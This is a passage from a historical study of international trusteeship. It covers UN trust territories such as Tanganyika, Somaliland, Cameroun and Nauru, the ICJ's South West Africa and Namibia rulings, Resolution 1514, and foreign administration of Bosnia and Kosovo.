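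The UN also arranged votes on a territory's future. Britain thought British Togoland was too small and poor to stand alone and wanted it to join the Gold Coast. Many of the Ewe people, whom the border divided, wanted to unite British and French Togoland. In a UN-supervised plebiscite in May 1956, 58 per cent chose union with the Gold Coast. The only other option on the ballot was continued trusteeship while the UN considered the question further, so voters could not choose a united Togoland.

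### Somaliland's ten years

The victors of the Second World War could not agree on what to do with Italy's colonies, so they left the decision to the General Assembly. In 1949 the Assembly decided to give Somaliland back to Italy, but only for ten years, after which the territory would become independent. Italy was in no position to bargain and also had to accept an advisory council of delegates from Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines. Jacobson writes that no other administering authority would allow a final date.

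Facing a deadline for independence, the Italians opened a school of administration in 1950, and by 1956 Somali officials ran all the districts and provinces. That year, men elected an assembly, and a Somali government took office under Italian supervision.

Somaliland was still not ready by the standards that other trustees applied. The United Nations' *Article 76*, an official digest of decisions on the aims of trusteeship, records Italy's statement to the Council in 1956 that the new state would probably be unable to balance its budget after 1960 and would need $4–5 million a year in aid. Italy and Ethiopia had not agreed on the border. The Council expressed concern, but the date for independence did not change. Somaliland became independent on 1 July 1960, five months early, so that it could unite with its British neighbour.

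### Why Britain refused a date for Tanganyika

In January 1952 the General Assembly asked the other administering authorities to estimate when their territories would be ready. According to the United Nations digest, none did. A UN mission that visited Tanganyika in 1954 therefore made its own estimate that the country could govern itself within twenty to twenty-five years. It made a similar estimate for Ruanda-Urundi.

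The mission had four members, from New Zealand, El Salvador, India and the United States. Its chairman, the New Zealander, dissented from the main recommendations. Alan Lennox-Boyd, the British colonial secretary, called a timetable "wholly unacceptable" (Hansard, March 1955) and said the decision was for "Her Majesty's Government alone". He also complained that the mission had paid too much attention to TANU and too little to chiefs and elected councils. The complaint had some basis, since TANU was only weeks old when the mission arrived.

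The mission's Indian member, Rikhi Jaipal, also represented India on the Council, so he could defend his own report there. In the UN Trusteeship Council's *Examination of conditions in the Trust Territory of Tanganyika* (1955), he answers Britain's position that, before self-government, the country needed a large body of educated people who could run it and had to develop its resources. Jaipal thought twenty to twenty-five years was long enough to train replacements for most of the 2,800 European officials, and that the World Bank could lend money for development. He added that Britain had voted for a much shorter term in Somaliland.

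Britain feared that setting a date for self-government would frighten off investors. Jaipal admitted that rapid political change might do so, but he thought a promise of self-government would win the nationalists' cooperation. France argued that a date was dangerous unless a territory was already close to ready. The worry was reasonable, because such a promise might be impossible to keep, but France's condition meant that people would get a date only when they had little need of one.

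The Council did not endorse the timetable, as Lennox-Boyd reported to the Commons that spring (Hansard, May 1955). In 1956, a proposal to ask the administering authorities again for estimates failed after two 7–7 votes. Seven of the Council's fourteen members then administered trust territories, so together they could block anything they all opposed. The Council settled for recommending intermediate targets, such as dates for educational and political reforms.

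In January 1959 British ministers and governors privately thought Tanganyika might become independent around 1970, but it became independent on 9 December 1961. Both sides in the 1955 debate had been badly wrong about the date. Tanganyikans had not suddenly met Britain's conditions, but TANU had built a mass following and won nearly every seat it contested, and the governor, Richard Turnbull, warned London that he could not hold the country by force if its leaders turned against him.

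### Who controlled progress towards readiness

The UN Trusteeship Council's *Conditions in Tanganyika* (1955) summarizes what each delegation said about the country that March. Four standards of readiness recur in the debate, and the British administration had most of the power over each.

| Standard | Tanganyika in the mid-1950s | What the administration decided |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy and education | Separate schools for Africans, Asians and Europeans, and few secondary places for Africans | How many schools to build, and for whom |
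| Trained officials | 112 students at Makerere College in Uganda, against a target of 200 by 1956 | Scholarships, recruitment and promotion |
| Revenue | Non-Africans provided most of it | Taxes, farm loans and grants of land to settlers |
| National unity | Equal numbers of unofficial seats in the legislature for three races, though 99 per cent of people were African | The division of seats, and whether to hold elections |

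Britain's representative had some good answers. Training a doctor took eight years, some parents opposed schooling for girls, and school taxes were fairly high for European and Asian families but very low for Africans. Fifty more students were due to go to Makerere. The administration could not have produced a nation of graduates by 1955, whatever it spent.

Some of the obstacles were rules that Britain could have changed quickly. African civil servants could not take part in politics, so the people with the most experience of government could not lead a party. Even New Zealand, which supported Britain on most points, doubted whether the new parties could find educated leaders in the smaller towns and asked for an exception to the ban outside the cities. The United Nations digest describes a similar case in a territory that was evidently New Guinea, where only two appointed members represented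 the indigenous people in the legislature. The administration said the only obstacle to appointing more was a shortage of competent people, but it excluded its own employees from appointment.

The British representative said the government would introduce elections in areas where people demanded them and where they were practical. The Soviet delegate, whose own country held no free elections, objected that the whole population would never demand them. Jaipal pointed out that without elections nobody could tell whether people supported the government's reforms.

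Officials trained or promoted people much faster once independence was close. In April 1960, Africans held 346 senior posts in Tanganyika's civil service. By independence, twenty months later, citizens held 1,170 out of 3,282. Some of those citizens may have been of European or Asian descent, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, and many of the new officials had little experience. Even so, the administration had evidently not been promoting Africans as fast as it could. Nyerere later recalled that the British left behind twelve doctors and two engineers, and that 85 per cent of adults could not read.

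### Van Bilsen's thirty-year plan for the Belgian Congo

The Belgian Congo was not a trust territory, so Belgium had to report little more than statistics to the UN. In December 1955 Jef Van Bilsen, who taught at a colonial institute in Antwerp, published a thirty-year plan for the colony's political emancipation. He thought Belgium should use those years to train Congolese doctors, engineers, officers and administrators, and he blamed Belgium, not the Congolese, for the lack of them. Belgian officials and newspapers attacked him as irresponsible for suggesting a date as early as the mid-1980s.

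In 1956 one group of educated Congolese welcomed a thirty-year plan, provided they had a say in it. Another, the ABAKO association led by Joseph Kasa-Vubu, demanded immediate emancipation. After riots in Léopoldville in January 1959, in which soldiers and police killed dozens of people, Belgium promised independence without naming a date. A year later, at a conference in Brussels, Belgium agreed to leave on 30 June 1960.

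Belgium had put more African children into primary school than most colonial powers had, but it had sent hardly any of them further. Counts of Congolese university graduates at independence range from sixteen to about thirty. Congolese held three of the more than 4,500 posts in the upper civil service, and the army had no Congolese officers. Within a week of independence, its soldiers mutinied against their Belgian commanders. Belgium sent troops without the new government's consent and helped the mining province of Katanga secede.

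### Petitions from French Cameroun

The Union des populations du Cameroun (UPC), founded in 1948, took the UN's promises seriously. It wanted French Cameroun to reunite with the British Cameroons and a date to be set for independence. Its leader, Ruben Um Nyobè, argued for both before a committee of the General Assembly in December 1952, and its supporters sent thousands of petitions.

In May 1955 fighting broke out between UPC supporters and the police, and officials counted about 26 deaths. France banned the UPC that July. The United Nations digest, which does not name the territory, records that the Council regretted these disorders and thought that dissolving the parties could not be a final solution. But the Council hoped that reforms and the administering authority's "policy of tranquilization" would return political life to normal.

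France held elections in French Cameroon in December 1956 without the UPC, which took up arms. French officers moved villagers into guarded camps, and a patrol killed the UPC's leader, Um Nyobè, in September 1958. In March 1959 the General Assembly agreed to end the trusteeship in January 1960. The UPC's exiled leaders had asked for new elections before independence, but the Assembly did not require them. France could therefore hand power to Ahmadou Ahidjo, who had never led a struggle against French rule. After independence, French troops helped him fight the UPC. The war killed tens of thousands of people.

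The historian Meredith Terretta quotes one disillusioned view in the title of a 2012 article: "We had been fooled into thinking that the UN watches over the entire world." In a letter that became public in August 2025, President Emmanuel Macron acknowledged that France had fought a war in Cameroon before and after independence. The Trusteeship Council had heard from the UPC, whose main demand the League would have rejected unread. Hearing from the UPC did not stop the French army, but it made the Council's failure to protect the petitioners more visible.

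### Nuclear tests and the American Pacific

American planners did much to bring trusteeship into the UN Charter. Cosgrove (1990) concludes in *The American Anti-Colonial Tradition and International Accountability for Dependent Peoples* that they acted mainly out of sincere opposition to colonialism, as long as American national interests were safe. The United States protected those interests in the Pacific islands it had captured from Japan by making the whole territory a "strategic area". This gave final authority to the Security Council, where the United States had a veto, rather than to the General Assembly.

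The United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands from 1946 to 1958, all but two of them after trusteeship began. The largest, Castle Bravo in March 1954, dropped fallout on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik. Many people on Rongelap developed radiation sickness before the Americans evacuated them two days later. They returned in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared contamination.

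In April 1954 Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to stop the American nuclear tests or, if they were absolutely necessary, to make them safer. The Trusteeship Council recommended precautions but let the tests continue. According to the United Nations digest, when the Council dealt with further petitions in 1956, it noted the American declaration that more tests were necessary for international peace and security. The UN Charter lists peace and security as the first aim of trusteeship, ahead of the inhabitants' advancement. The United States could therefore present testing in the islands as part of its duty as trustee.

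Military interests also delayed the end of the trusteeship. In 1979 Palau's voters approved a constitution that barred nuclear weapons from its territory unless three-quarters of voters agreed. The United States wanted an agreement that would give it military rights there in return for aid. Palauans voted on versions of the agreement seven times between 1983 and 1990, and each time a majority voted in favour but fell short of three-quarters. In 1992 they lowered the requirement to a simple majority, and the next year 68 per cent approved the agreement. Palau, the last trust territory, became independent on 1 October 1994, and the Trusteeship Council suspended its work a month later.

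### Resolution 1514

Seventeen new states, all but one of them African, joined the UN in 1960. That December the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, which 43 African and Asian countries had sponsored. Eighty-nine states voted for it and none against. Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States were among the nine that abstained.

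The UN General Assembly (1960) declared that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". It also called for "immediate steps" to transfer all powers "without any conditions or reservations". This ruled out a test of readiness, even if a colonial government argued that its reason for delay was genuine and therefore not a pretext. The transfer depended only on what the people themselves freely wanted.

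Iran's delegate, Majid Rahnema, recalled in another debate that session that several powers had long made independence depend on reaching a certain economic, social and educational level (United Nations). According to the United Nations yearbook, Britain's delegate answered Soviet attacks on his country's record by saying that some 500 million people had gained independence from British rule since 1939, while the Soviet Union had absorbed 22 million people by force. He was right about Soviet hypocrisy, but most of the resolution's sponsors had no empires of their own.

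Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind governments as treaties do. Portugal ignored this one and fought to keep its African colonies until 1974. But the declaration helped establish self-determination as a legal right. *Trusteeship Council* (Wilde 2018) describes this right as a repudiation of trusteeship and other forms of colonial rule.

### Did hurried exits leave weak states?

The best objection to Resolution 1514 is that people can suffer when their country is unprepared for independence, no matter who is to blame. In July 1960 Congolese civilians suffered from the lack of a working army and civil service, even though Belgium was at fault. Even the more orderly transfers of power left fragile governments. In January 1964 Tanganyika's soldiers mutinied, and Nyerere had to ask for British troops to disarm them. Somalia's state collapsed in 1991.

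The Congo is strong evidence that it is dangerous for a colonial ruler to leave suddenly after decades without training. But it does not show that Belgium would have used more time well, since Belgium had already ruled for 52 years and had condemned the man who proposed a training plan. Portugal stayed in Mozambique until 1975, and when it left, about nine in ten people there could not read. Both rulers spent more years treating the lack of educated Africans as a reason to stay than working to fix it.

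Somalia is harder to interpret. The country held competitive elections in the 1960s, and its first president left office peacefully after losing a vote in 1967. A military coup followed in 1969, then a long dictatorship and a disastrous war with Ethiopia over territory that many Somalis considered theirs. The unsettled border was a failure of preparation, but three decades of decisions made after the Italians left also preceded the state's collapse.

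A shortage of graduates also did not guarantee failure. Botswana had 22 university graduates at independence in 1966, according to Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson's *An African Success Story* (2003), about as many as the far larger Congo had in 1960. It has held regular elections ever since and became one of Africa's richest countries. Diamonds helped, but the Congo had great mineral wealth too, and the three economists give more credit to institutions that predated British rule and to the choices of Botswana's leaders. The number of graduates was therefore a poor test of whether a people could govern itself, though more graduates would have helped any new government.

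The General Assembly could have answered the objection by requiring departing rulers to train officials and help pay for the new state. Somaliland's trusteeship had come closest to this, with a fixed date for independence, foreign advisers in the territory and officials who had to prepare their replacements. Resolution 1514 required a quick transfer of power but did not oblige the old rulers to address the shortages they left behind.

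## South West Africa and Nauru: trustees taken to court

Resolution 1514 called on colonial rulers to leave, but the General Assembly had no way to make them. Governments twice asked the International Court of Justice to enforce the "sacred trust" as a legal duty. Ethiopia and Liberia sued South Africa in 1960 over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia, and lost because the judges decided the two countries had no right to complain. Nauru sued Australia in 1989 over phosphate mining under trusteeship, and Australia settled before the judges ruled on its conduct.

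### The 1950 opinion: no rights without duties

In 1946 South Africa's prime minister, Jan Smuts, who had devised the mandates plan, asked the UN General Assembly to let his country annex South West Africa. His government reported that 208,850 Africans there favoured this and 33,520 opposed it. Officials had put the question to chiefs and headmen at meetings, without a ballot. The Assembly refused. South Africa would not let the Herero chief Hosea Kutako travel to the UN, so an Anglican priest, Michael Scott, went to speak for the Herero.

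In 1948 the National Party won South Africa's election on a promise of apartheid, a system of racial separation under white rule. The new government stopped sending reports to the UN and gave white voters in South West Africa seats in the South African parliament. It argued that the mandate had lapsed when the League dissolved in April 1946. But in 1946 South Africa's delegate had told the League's last Assembly that South Africa would regard the dissolution "as in no way diminishing its obligations under the Mandate". This suggests that the government adopted the argument later than 1946, the date given in Africa Portal's *South West Africa And The International Court* (2023).

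The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which guides the UN but does not bind a government. The Court's *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950) rejected South Africa's argument. The Court reasoned that South Africa could not keep its powers under the mandate while dropping its duties, because the mandate was its only source of authority in the territory. If the mandate had lapsed, South Africa's right to govern had lapsed too.

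By twelve votes to two, the judges found that South Africa still had to send reports and petitions, now to the General Assembly. They agreed unanimously that it could not change the territory's status alone. But they decided, by eight votes to six, that it did not have to place the territory under UN trusteeship, because the Charter's trusteeship system relied on agreements and nobody can be forced to agree. South West Africa therefore remained a mandate, the only one left. The judges added that the UN's supervision should not exceed the League's.

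That limit mattered to petitioners because the League had never let them speak in person. In 1956 the Court advised that the UN could hear them, since the League's Council could have allowed hearings even though it had refused to. South Africa accepted neither opinion. In December 1959 its police shot dead at least eleven people in Windhoek protesting against their removal to a segregated township.

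### The 1962 judgment: Ethiopia and Liberia may sue

Unlike an advisory opinion, a judgment between states is binding, and Article 7 of the mandate seemed to allow one. In it, South Africa had agreed that another member of the League could take "any dispute whatever" about the mandate to the League's court. Ethiopia and Liberia had both been members. As set out in the International Court of Justice's *South West Africa Cases (Ethiopia v. South Africa; Liberia v. South Africa)* (1962), they claimed, among other things, that South Africa practised apartheid in the territory, had failed to promote the inhabitants' well-being "to the utmost", and suppressed the rights they needed to progress towards self-government.

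South Africa raised four objections before the judges could consider any of this. It argued that the mandate was no longer a treaty in force, that the League no longer had any members, that Article 7 did not cover a dispute about how the inhabitants were treated, and that the parties had not tried to negotiate. The judges rejected all four by eight votes to seven. They found that years of deadlock at the UN showed negotiation was useless, and that the League's members had agreed in 1946 that the mandates would continue.

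On the third objection, the majority reasoned that South Africa could veto any decision against it in the League Council, and that the Council could not sue. A lawsuit by a member state was therefore the "final bulwark of protection" for the inhabitants. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the judgment, League members had "a legal right or interest" in how South Africa treated the inhabitants.

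South Africa then defended apartheid itself as the proper way to carry out the trust, arguing that peoples at different stages of development needed to advance separately. In 1964 a government commission had proposed dividing the territory into a large white area and ten "homelands", which would give about 40 per cent of the land to more than 80 per cent of the people. Ethiopia and Liberia stopped disputing South Africa's account of the facts and argued that official racial discrimination was unlawful whatever its purpose. This meant the judges did not have to assess whether apartheid benefited the people under it. They heard arguments and witnesses from March to November 1965 and declined South Africa's invitation to inspect the territory.

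### The 1966 judgment: nobody may enforce the trust

In the *South-West Africa Cases (Second Phase)* (1966), the International Court of Justice rejected Ethiopia and Liberia's claims against South Africa without addressing apartheid. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Percy Spender of Australia, cast the deciding vote. The court divided the mandate's provisions into two kinds. A few gave League members rights for themselves or their citizens, and a member could sue over those. The rest governed how South Africa treated the inhabitants, and the court held that South Africa owed those duties to the League as a body, so Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal interest in them.

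The two countries had argued that every civilized nation had an interest in a sacred trust of civilization. The majority answered that a moral ideal creates legal rights only where a legal text provides them. It also refused to recognize an *actio popularis*, a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest. It accepted that nobody might now be able to demand that the mandate be carried out, but said that judges could not invent a right to prevent this.

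| Who might have enforced the trust | Obstacle after 1966 |
|---|---|
| The inhabitants | Only states can bring cases to the Court |
| The League Council | It no longer existed, and had never been able to sue |
| The UN General Assembly | It could request only advisory opinions, which South Africa ignored |
| Former League members | They had no legal interest in the inhabitants' treatment |

A charity may have no identifiable beneficiary who can sue, so English law lets the Attorney General sue on the public's behalf. The 1962 majority had in effect given League members that role.

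The majority's best argument was that a government could hardly administer a territory if forty or fifty states could each take it to court over their own idea of good government. Its reading of Article 7 is harder to defend. South West Africa was a class C mandate, which did not guarantee other countries equal trade. Almost the only benefit it gave League members was the right of their missionaries to work there, so the majority's reading implies that the drafters wrote "any dispute whatever" to protect missionaries. The judgment also undid most of what the Court had decided in 1962. The majority explained that a ruling on preliminary objections never settles the merits, but the Court had let the parties argue about apartheid for more than three years before telling the applicants that they had no standing.

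No judge had changed sides since 1962. Six of the seven judges in the 1966 majority had dissented in 1962, and the seventh was new, according to the lists of judges in a digest by the American lawyer William Bishop. One judge from the 1962 majority had died and another was ill. Muhammad Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan, who had returned to the Court for a second term in 1964, later said he stood aside because Spender told him that most of the judges thought he should. Philip Jessup, the American judge, wrote in dissent that the judgment was "completely unfounded in law".

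### The 1971 opinion: South Africa must leave

In October 1966 the General Assembly voted 114 to 2 to end the mandate and take responsibility for the territory, which it renamed Namibia two years later. South Africa stayed, and in 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal. That July the Council asked the International Court of Justice what this meant for other states. The Court answered in *Legal consequences for States of the continued presence of South Africa* (1971).

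The International Court of Justice advised, by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa was in Namibia illegally and had to withdraw. It treated the mandate as an agreement that the UN could end after a fundamental breach by South Africa. It also advised, by eleven votes to four, that UN members must not recognize South Africa's rule there or help to maintain it. The court made an exception for acts such as registering births and marriages, because ignoring these would hurt the Namibians.

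The British judge Gerald Fitzmaurice dissented, arguing that the League could not have revoked South Africa's mandate without its consent, so the UN could not have inherited a power to do so. This was a serious objection, because the Court had said in 1950 that UN supervision should go no further than the League's. But if Fitzmaurice was right, a trustee could break every term of its mandate and still keep the territory.

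The judges also ruled that a trustee could no longer defend racially discriminatory laws by pleading good intentions. South Africa had offered more evidence that apartheid served the inhabitants' welfare, but the judges declined it because the discrimination was plain from the laws themselves. They added that the aim of the sacred trust was now the peoples' self-determination and independence, although nobody had promised independence to a class C mandate in 1919.

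### How the occupation ended

South Africa rejected the opinion, but Namibians used it. Within days, the leaders of the two main black Lutheran churches wrote an open letter to Prime Minister John Vorster supporting independence. That December, more than 13,000 contract workers went on strike against a system that bound them to one employer and kept them from their families.

The main liberation movement, the South West Africa People's Organization (SWAPO), had given up on the Court in 1966 and begun fighting that August. The war remained small until Angola became independent in 1975 and gave SWAPO bases. South African forces then attacked SWAPO across the border and fought Angolan and Cuban troops. More than 20,000 people died, mostly Namibians and Angolans. SWAPO also imprisoned hundreds of its own members as suspected spies, and many never came back.

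In 1978 the Security Council adopted a plan for elections in Namibia under UN supervision. South Africa accepted it in principle but stalled for ten years. From 1981 the United States helped it stall by insisting that Cuban troops leave Angola first, though this demand later became the basis of the settlement. By 1988 South Africa had fought to a stalemate around the Angolan town of Cuito Cuanavale, and Cuban forces had moved close to the Namibian border. Foreign banks had stopped lending to South Africa in 1985, the U.S. Congress had imposed sanctions in 1986, and white families were losing conscripted sons. The Soviet Union wanted to spend less on distant wars. In December 1988 South Africa agreed to leave Namibia and Cuba agreed to leave Angola.

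SWAPO won 57 per cent of the vote in November 1989, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990. Military and financial pressure forced South Africa out, nearly nineteen years after the Court had told it to leave. The Court's opinions probably influenced what replaced South African rule. After 1978 South Africa set up two local administrations it had chosen itself, and no other government recognized either.

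### Nauru: the trustees as customers

Nauru is a Pacific island of 21 square kilometres that once held some of the world's richest phosphate, which farmers use as fertilizer. In July 1919, before the League had issued a mandate, Australia, Britain and New Zealand agreed to buy out the mining company and run the business through three British Phosphate Commissioners. Britain and Australia could each take 42 per cent of the phosphate and New Zealand 16 per cent. The three countries paid only the cost of production, while the commissioners charged other buyers the market price. The same three governments held the mandate and later the UN trusteeship, with Australia as administrator.

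An English trustee who bought the trust's property this way would have broken the ban on self-dealing. Suppose a ton of phosphate sells for £3 elsewhere and costs £2 to produce, including a small royalty to the Nauruans. Buyers in the three countries, who pay cost price, save £1 million a year on a million tons. If the royalty rises by two shillings a ton, they pay another £100,000. The officials who were supposed to protect the Nauruans' income worked for governments that wanted it kept low. The League's Permanent Mandates Commission and the UN Trusteeship Council both asked about the royalty, but for decades it remained only pence per ton, and the commissioners did not show the Nauruans their accounts.

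Miners left behind a field of coral pinnacles, some taller than a house, where nobody could farm or build. In the early 1960s Australia offered to resettle the Nauruans on Curtis Island, off Queensland, with Australian citizenship and local self-government. The offer was fairly generous, and a UN mission had thought resettlement the only solution. But Australia refused them sovereignty, and the head chief, Hammer DeRoburt, feared that they would disappear as a people. The Nauruans turned down the offer in 1964.

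The General Assembly then called for Nauru to become independent by 31 January 1968 and for the land to be restored. Australia had doubted that some 3,000 people could run a state, but Nauru became independent on that date. Under a 1967 agreement, the partner governments began paying about A$11 a ton, and the Nauruans bought the mining equipment for A$21 million. The partners would not accept responsibility for the third of the island already mined.

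### Nauru's lawsuit and the settlement

Independence made Nauru a state, so it could sue in its own name, which the Namibians never could. In May 1989 it accused Australia of breaching the trusteeship agreement and the UN Charter. It left out Britain and New Zealand, largely because of limits on what they had agreed to let the Court decide. Australia objected that Nauru had given up its claims at independence, that the UN had ended the trusteeship without reserving any, that twenty years was too long to wait, and that the Court could not judge Australia's conduct without also judging that of Britain and New Zealand.

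In June 1992 the Court ruled by nine votes to four that the main case could go ahead. It found no clear waiver of Nauru's claims and noted that Nauru had raised the damaged land with Australia soon after independence. It decided it could judge Australia's part without first ruling on the other two governments, and left open whether Australia might owe the whole sum or only a share. It excluded a claim to the commissioners' overseas assets because Nauru had added it too late.

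Australia settled the case in August 1993 for A$107 million without admitting liability, so the judges never decided whether a UN trustee may buy the resources of the territory it governs at cost. Australia agreed to pay A$57 million early and the rest over twenty years, and Britain and New Zealand each contributed A$12 million. After independence, Nauru's governments mined most of the remaining phosphate and lost much of the proceeds in bad investments, and little of the land has recovered. These failures do not excuse the trustees, who had a duty to keep the wealth for the Nauruans, and the Nauruans had the right to manage it themselves even if they did so badly.

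The people of Banaba, a nearby island under ordinary British colonial rule, had less success in an English court. The same commissioners had mined their land, and the British official who set the royalty in 1931 worked for a government that bought the phosphate. The Banabans argued that this was self-dealing. Robert Megarry ruled in *Tito v Waddell (No 2)* in 1976, after more than 200 days of hearings, that Britain's duty to them was a "trust in the higher sense", meaning a governmental responsibility that courts do not enforce. The U.S. Supreme Court used much the same reasoning when it ruled against the Navajos in 2023.

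### What later judges took from these cases

The Court began retreating from its 1966 ruling within four years. In a 1970 case about a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain, it remarked that every state has a legal interest in seeing certain obligations met, including protection from racial discrimination. In July 2022 it let The Gambia sue Myanmar over the alleged genocide of the Rohingya, though no Gambian had suffered, because all parties to the Genocide Convention share an interest in its observance. South Africa, the defendant in the 1966 case, relied on the same rule when it sued Israel in December 2023. Under some treaties, states can now sue over breaches that did not harm them, as Ethiopia and Liberia had tried to do, but only if the defendant has accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

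The 1971 opinion has had more influence on cases about territory. In 1965 Britain separated the Chagos Archipelago from its colony of Mauritius, and it then removed the inhabitants to make room for an American base on Diego Garcia. In February 2019 the Court drew on its Namibia opinion for the right of colonial peoples to self-determination, and advised by thirteen votes to one that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonization of Mauritius and had to end its rule over the islands as rapidly as possible. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to transfer sovereignty to Mauritius and keep the base for at least 99 years. Two Chagossian women, who complained that the two governments had settled the islands' future without consulting the expelled islanders, won an injunction that delayed the signing by a few hours.

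In July 2024 the judges advised by eleven votes to four that Israel's continued presence in the occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful and had to end as rapidly as possible. As in 1971, they told other states not to recognize the situation or help to maintain it. Some dissenting judges thought the comparison with Namibia went too far. South Africa's only title was a mandate the UN had ended, whereas the law of war allows a state to occupy territory for a time, and Israel cites threats to its security. The majority answered that Israel was using its position to annex land and deny Palestinians self-determination, which security concerns could not justify. The General Assembly demanded withdrawal by September 2025, and Israel did not comply. In October 2025 the Court advised that Israel must also let UN agencies deliver aid to Gaza.

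## International administrations in Bosnia, Kosovo, East Timor and Gaza

When Palau became independent in October 1994, the Trusteeship Council had no territories left to supervise. Little more than a year later, foreign officials were again overseeing a government, this time in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and in 1999 the UN took over Kosovo and East Timor. Diplomats argued that war had wrecked local institutions or left local leaders unable to work together, and that outsiders should govern until new institutions could. They no longer claimed that the governed belonged to a lower race or civilization.

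The new administrators took their authority from peace agreements and Security Council resolutions, not from the UN's old trusteeship system. Article 78 of the Charter excludes territories that have become UN members from that system, because members are supposed to be sovereign equals, and Bosnia had joined in 1992. Igarashi (2009), in *Jan Smuts' Mandates Plan*, finds that the new administrations still closely resemble what Smuts proposed in 1918. Both arrangements aimed at self-determination, gave outsiders wide authority, and depended on a council led by the great powers. But Smuts's original plan, which covered the fallen empires of Europe and the Middle East, barred the League of Nations from imposing a government on a people who did not want it, a restriction that did not apply to Bosnia's foreign supervisor.

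### The Bonn powers in Bosnia

The Dayton Agreement ended Bosnia's war in December 1995. It divided the country into a mostly Serb Republika Srpska and a Federation of Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats, under a weak central government in which each of the three peoples could block laws. It also created a High Representative, a foreign diplomat to oversee the civilian side of the peace. The article *Bosnia reclaiming local power from international authority* points out that his job description used verbs such as "monitor", "co-ordinate" and "facilitate", which do not suggest a ruler. But the agreement made him the "final authority" on what its civilian provisions meant.

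In December 1997 the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and organizations that oversees the Dayton peace agreement, met in Bonn. Its *PIC Bonn Conclusions* welcomed the High Representative's intention to make "binding decisions, as he judges necessary". He could impose measures when Bosnian leaders failed to agree, and act against officials whom he himself found in breach of the agreement. On paper, the Council approved his reading of his existing powers rather than granting him new ones. Republika Srpska (2018) called the Bonn powers "legally fictitious" in a report to the Security Council. Its leaders had lost more through these powers than anyone else, and the Security Council had repeatedly endorsed the powers, but the wording of the Dayton agreement gives the objection some support.

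Carlos Westendorp, then the High Representative, imposed a citizenship law within a week, according to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Verification/Monitoring Mechanism*. He was also going to design Bosnia's car licence plates, which its leaders could not agree on. The old plates showed which side of the war a driver came from, so people had been afraid to cross the former front lines. The Independent reported that when journalists asked Westendorp whether Bosnia had become a protectorate, he answered "not yet".

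Later High Representatives went further, removing the elected president of Republika Srpska in 1999 and the Croat member of Bosnia's presidency in 2001. In June 2004 Paddy Ashdown, a former British party leader, dismissed about sixty Bosnian Serb officials in a day, mainly over the failure to arrest war crimes suspects. The dismissals took effect at once, and the officials could not hold public office again until a High Representative lifted the ban.

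The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers at the Council of Europe, reviewed the High Representative's powers in March 2005. It thought the imposed laws had generally benefited Bosnians, above all by letting them move freely and helping refugees return. But it found it unacceptable that a political official could dismiss people without a fair hearing or an appeal. Bosnia's Constitutional Court could check what an imposed law contained, but not whether there had been good reason to impose it. The commission also warned of a "dependency culture", because local politicians had no incentive to accept a painful compromise if the High Representative would impose the law anyway. It wanted independent experts to approve any further dismissals while he gradually gave up the powers. Ashdown told Bosnia's parliament that he substantially agreed (*Speech by the High Representative and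 European Union Special Representative, Paddy Ashdown*).

Any trustee who says he is preparing people to govern themselves risks making them dependent on him. Mill's legitimate despot was supposed to teach his subjects to do without him. But Bosnian politicians learned that they did not have to resolve deadlocks themselves if a High Representative always did it for them.

In 2006 the Constitutional Court ruled that dismissed officials were entitled to some legal remedy. The next High Representative, Christian Schwarz-Schilling, responded by ordering that no Bosnian court could hear a challenge to his decisions without his consent. The European Court of Human Rights also refused to hear the officials' complaints, because it attributed the dismissals to the UN, over which it had no jurisdiction.

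The Peace Implementation Council had planned to close the Office of the High Representative in Bosnia in 2007. In 2008 it made closure depend on five objectives and two conditions. One of the conditions is a favourable assessment by the council's own steering board. Bosnia has still not passed a law on how to divide state property, which is one of the objectives.

Christian Schmidt, a German politician who became High Representative in 2021, changed Bosnia's election rules just after the polls closed in the 2022 election. In 2023 he made it a crime to disobey his decisions, and in 2025 a Bosnian court convicted Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, of that crime. Dodik had a trial and an appeal, unlike the officials Ashdown had dismissed.

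Schmidt resigned in May 2026, citing "huge and unexpected" American pressure, according to AFP's *US diplomat named acting Bosnia top envoy* (2026). The United States wants the next High Representative to hand power to Bosnian institutions, and Russia wants the office closed immediately. Serb and Croat leaders in Bosnia want to abolish the post or reduce its powers. Mondo's *Počinje dvodnevno zasjedanje PIC-a u Sarajevu* reports that Washington and European governments rejected each other's candidates. Louis Crishock, the American deputy who took over temporarily in July, said in December that he would carry out the full mandate until they agreed on a successor (N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*). Bosnians had elected a new presidency in October but had no vote on the choice of High Representative, who can overrule it.

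### Kosovo's standards before status

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia to stop its forces from killing and expelling Kosovo's Albanians. Security Council Resolution 1244 then put Kosovo under a UN mission, whose head held all legislative and executive power and could appoint and remove judges. The Council did not decide whether Kosovo would become independent. Albanians, about nine-tenths of the population, wanted independence, and Serbia and Russia opposed it.

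Michael Steiner, who led the mission, told the Council in 2002 that Kosovo would have to meet certain standards before anyone discussed its status. The eight standards the UN published in December 2003 covered democratic institutions, the rule of law, freedom of movement, the return of refugees and minority rights, the economy, property rights, dialogue with Belgrade, and the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency force made up largely of former guerrillas. Diplomats promised to review progress in mid-2005.

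The conditions set for Kosovo were more detailed than those the League had set for Iraq. The elected Kosovo government could not meet several of them alone. The UN controlled the police and the courts, so it was largely responsible for the rule of law. Kosovo's unsettled status also hurt the economy, because it put off investors and prevented the government from borrowing as a state.

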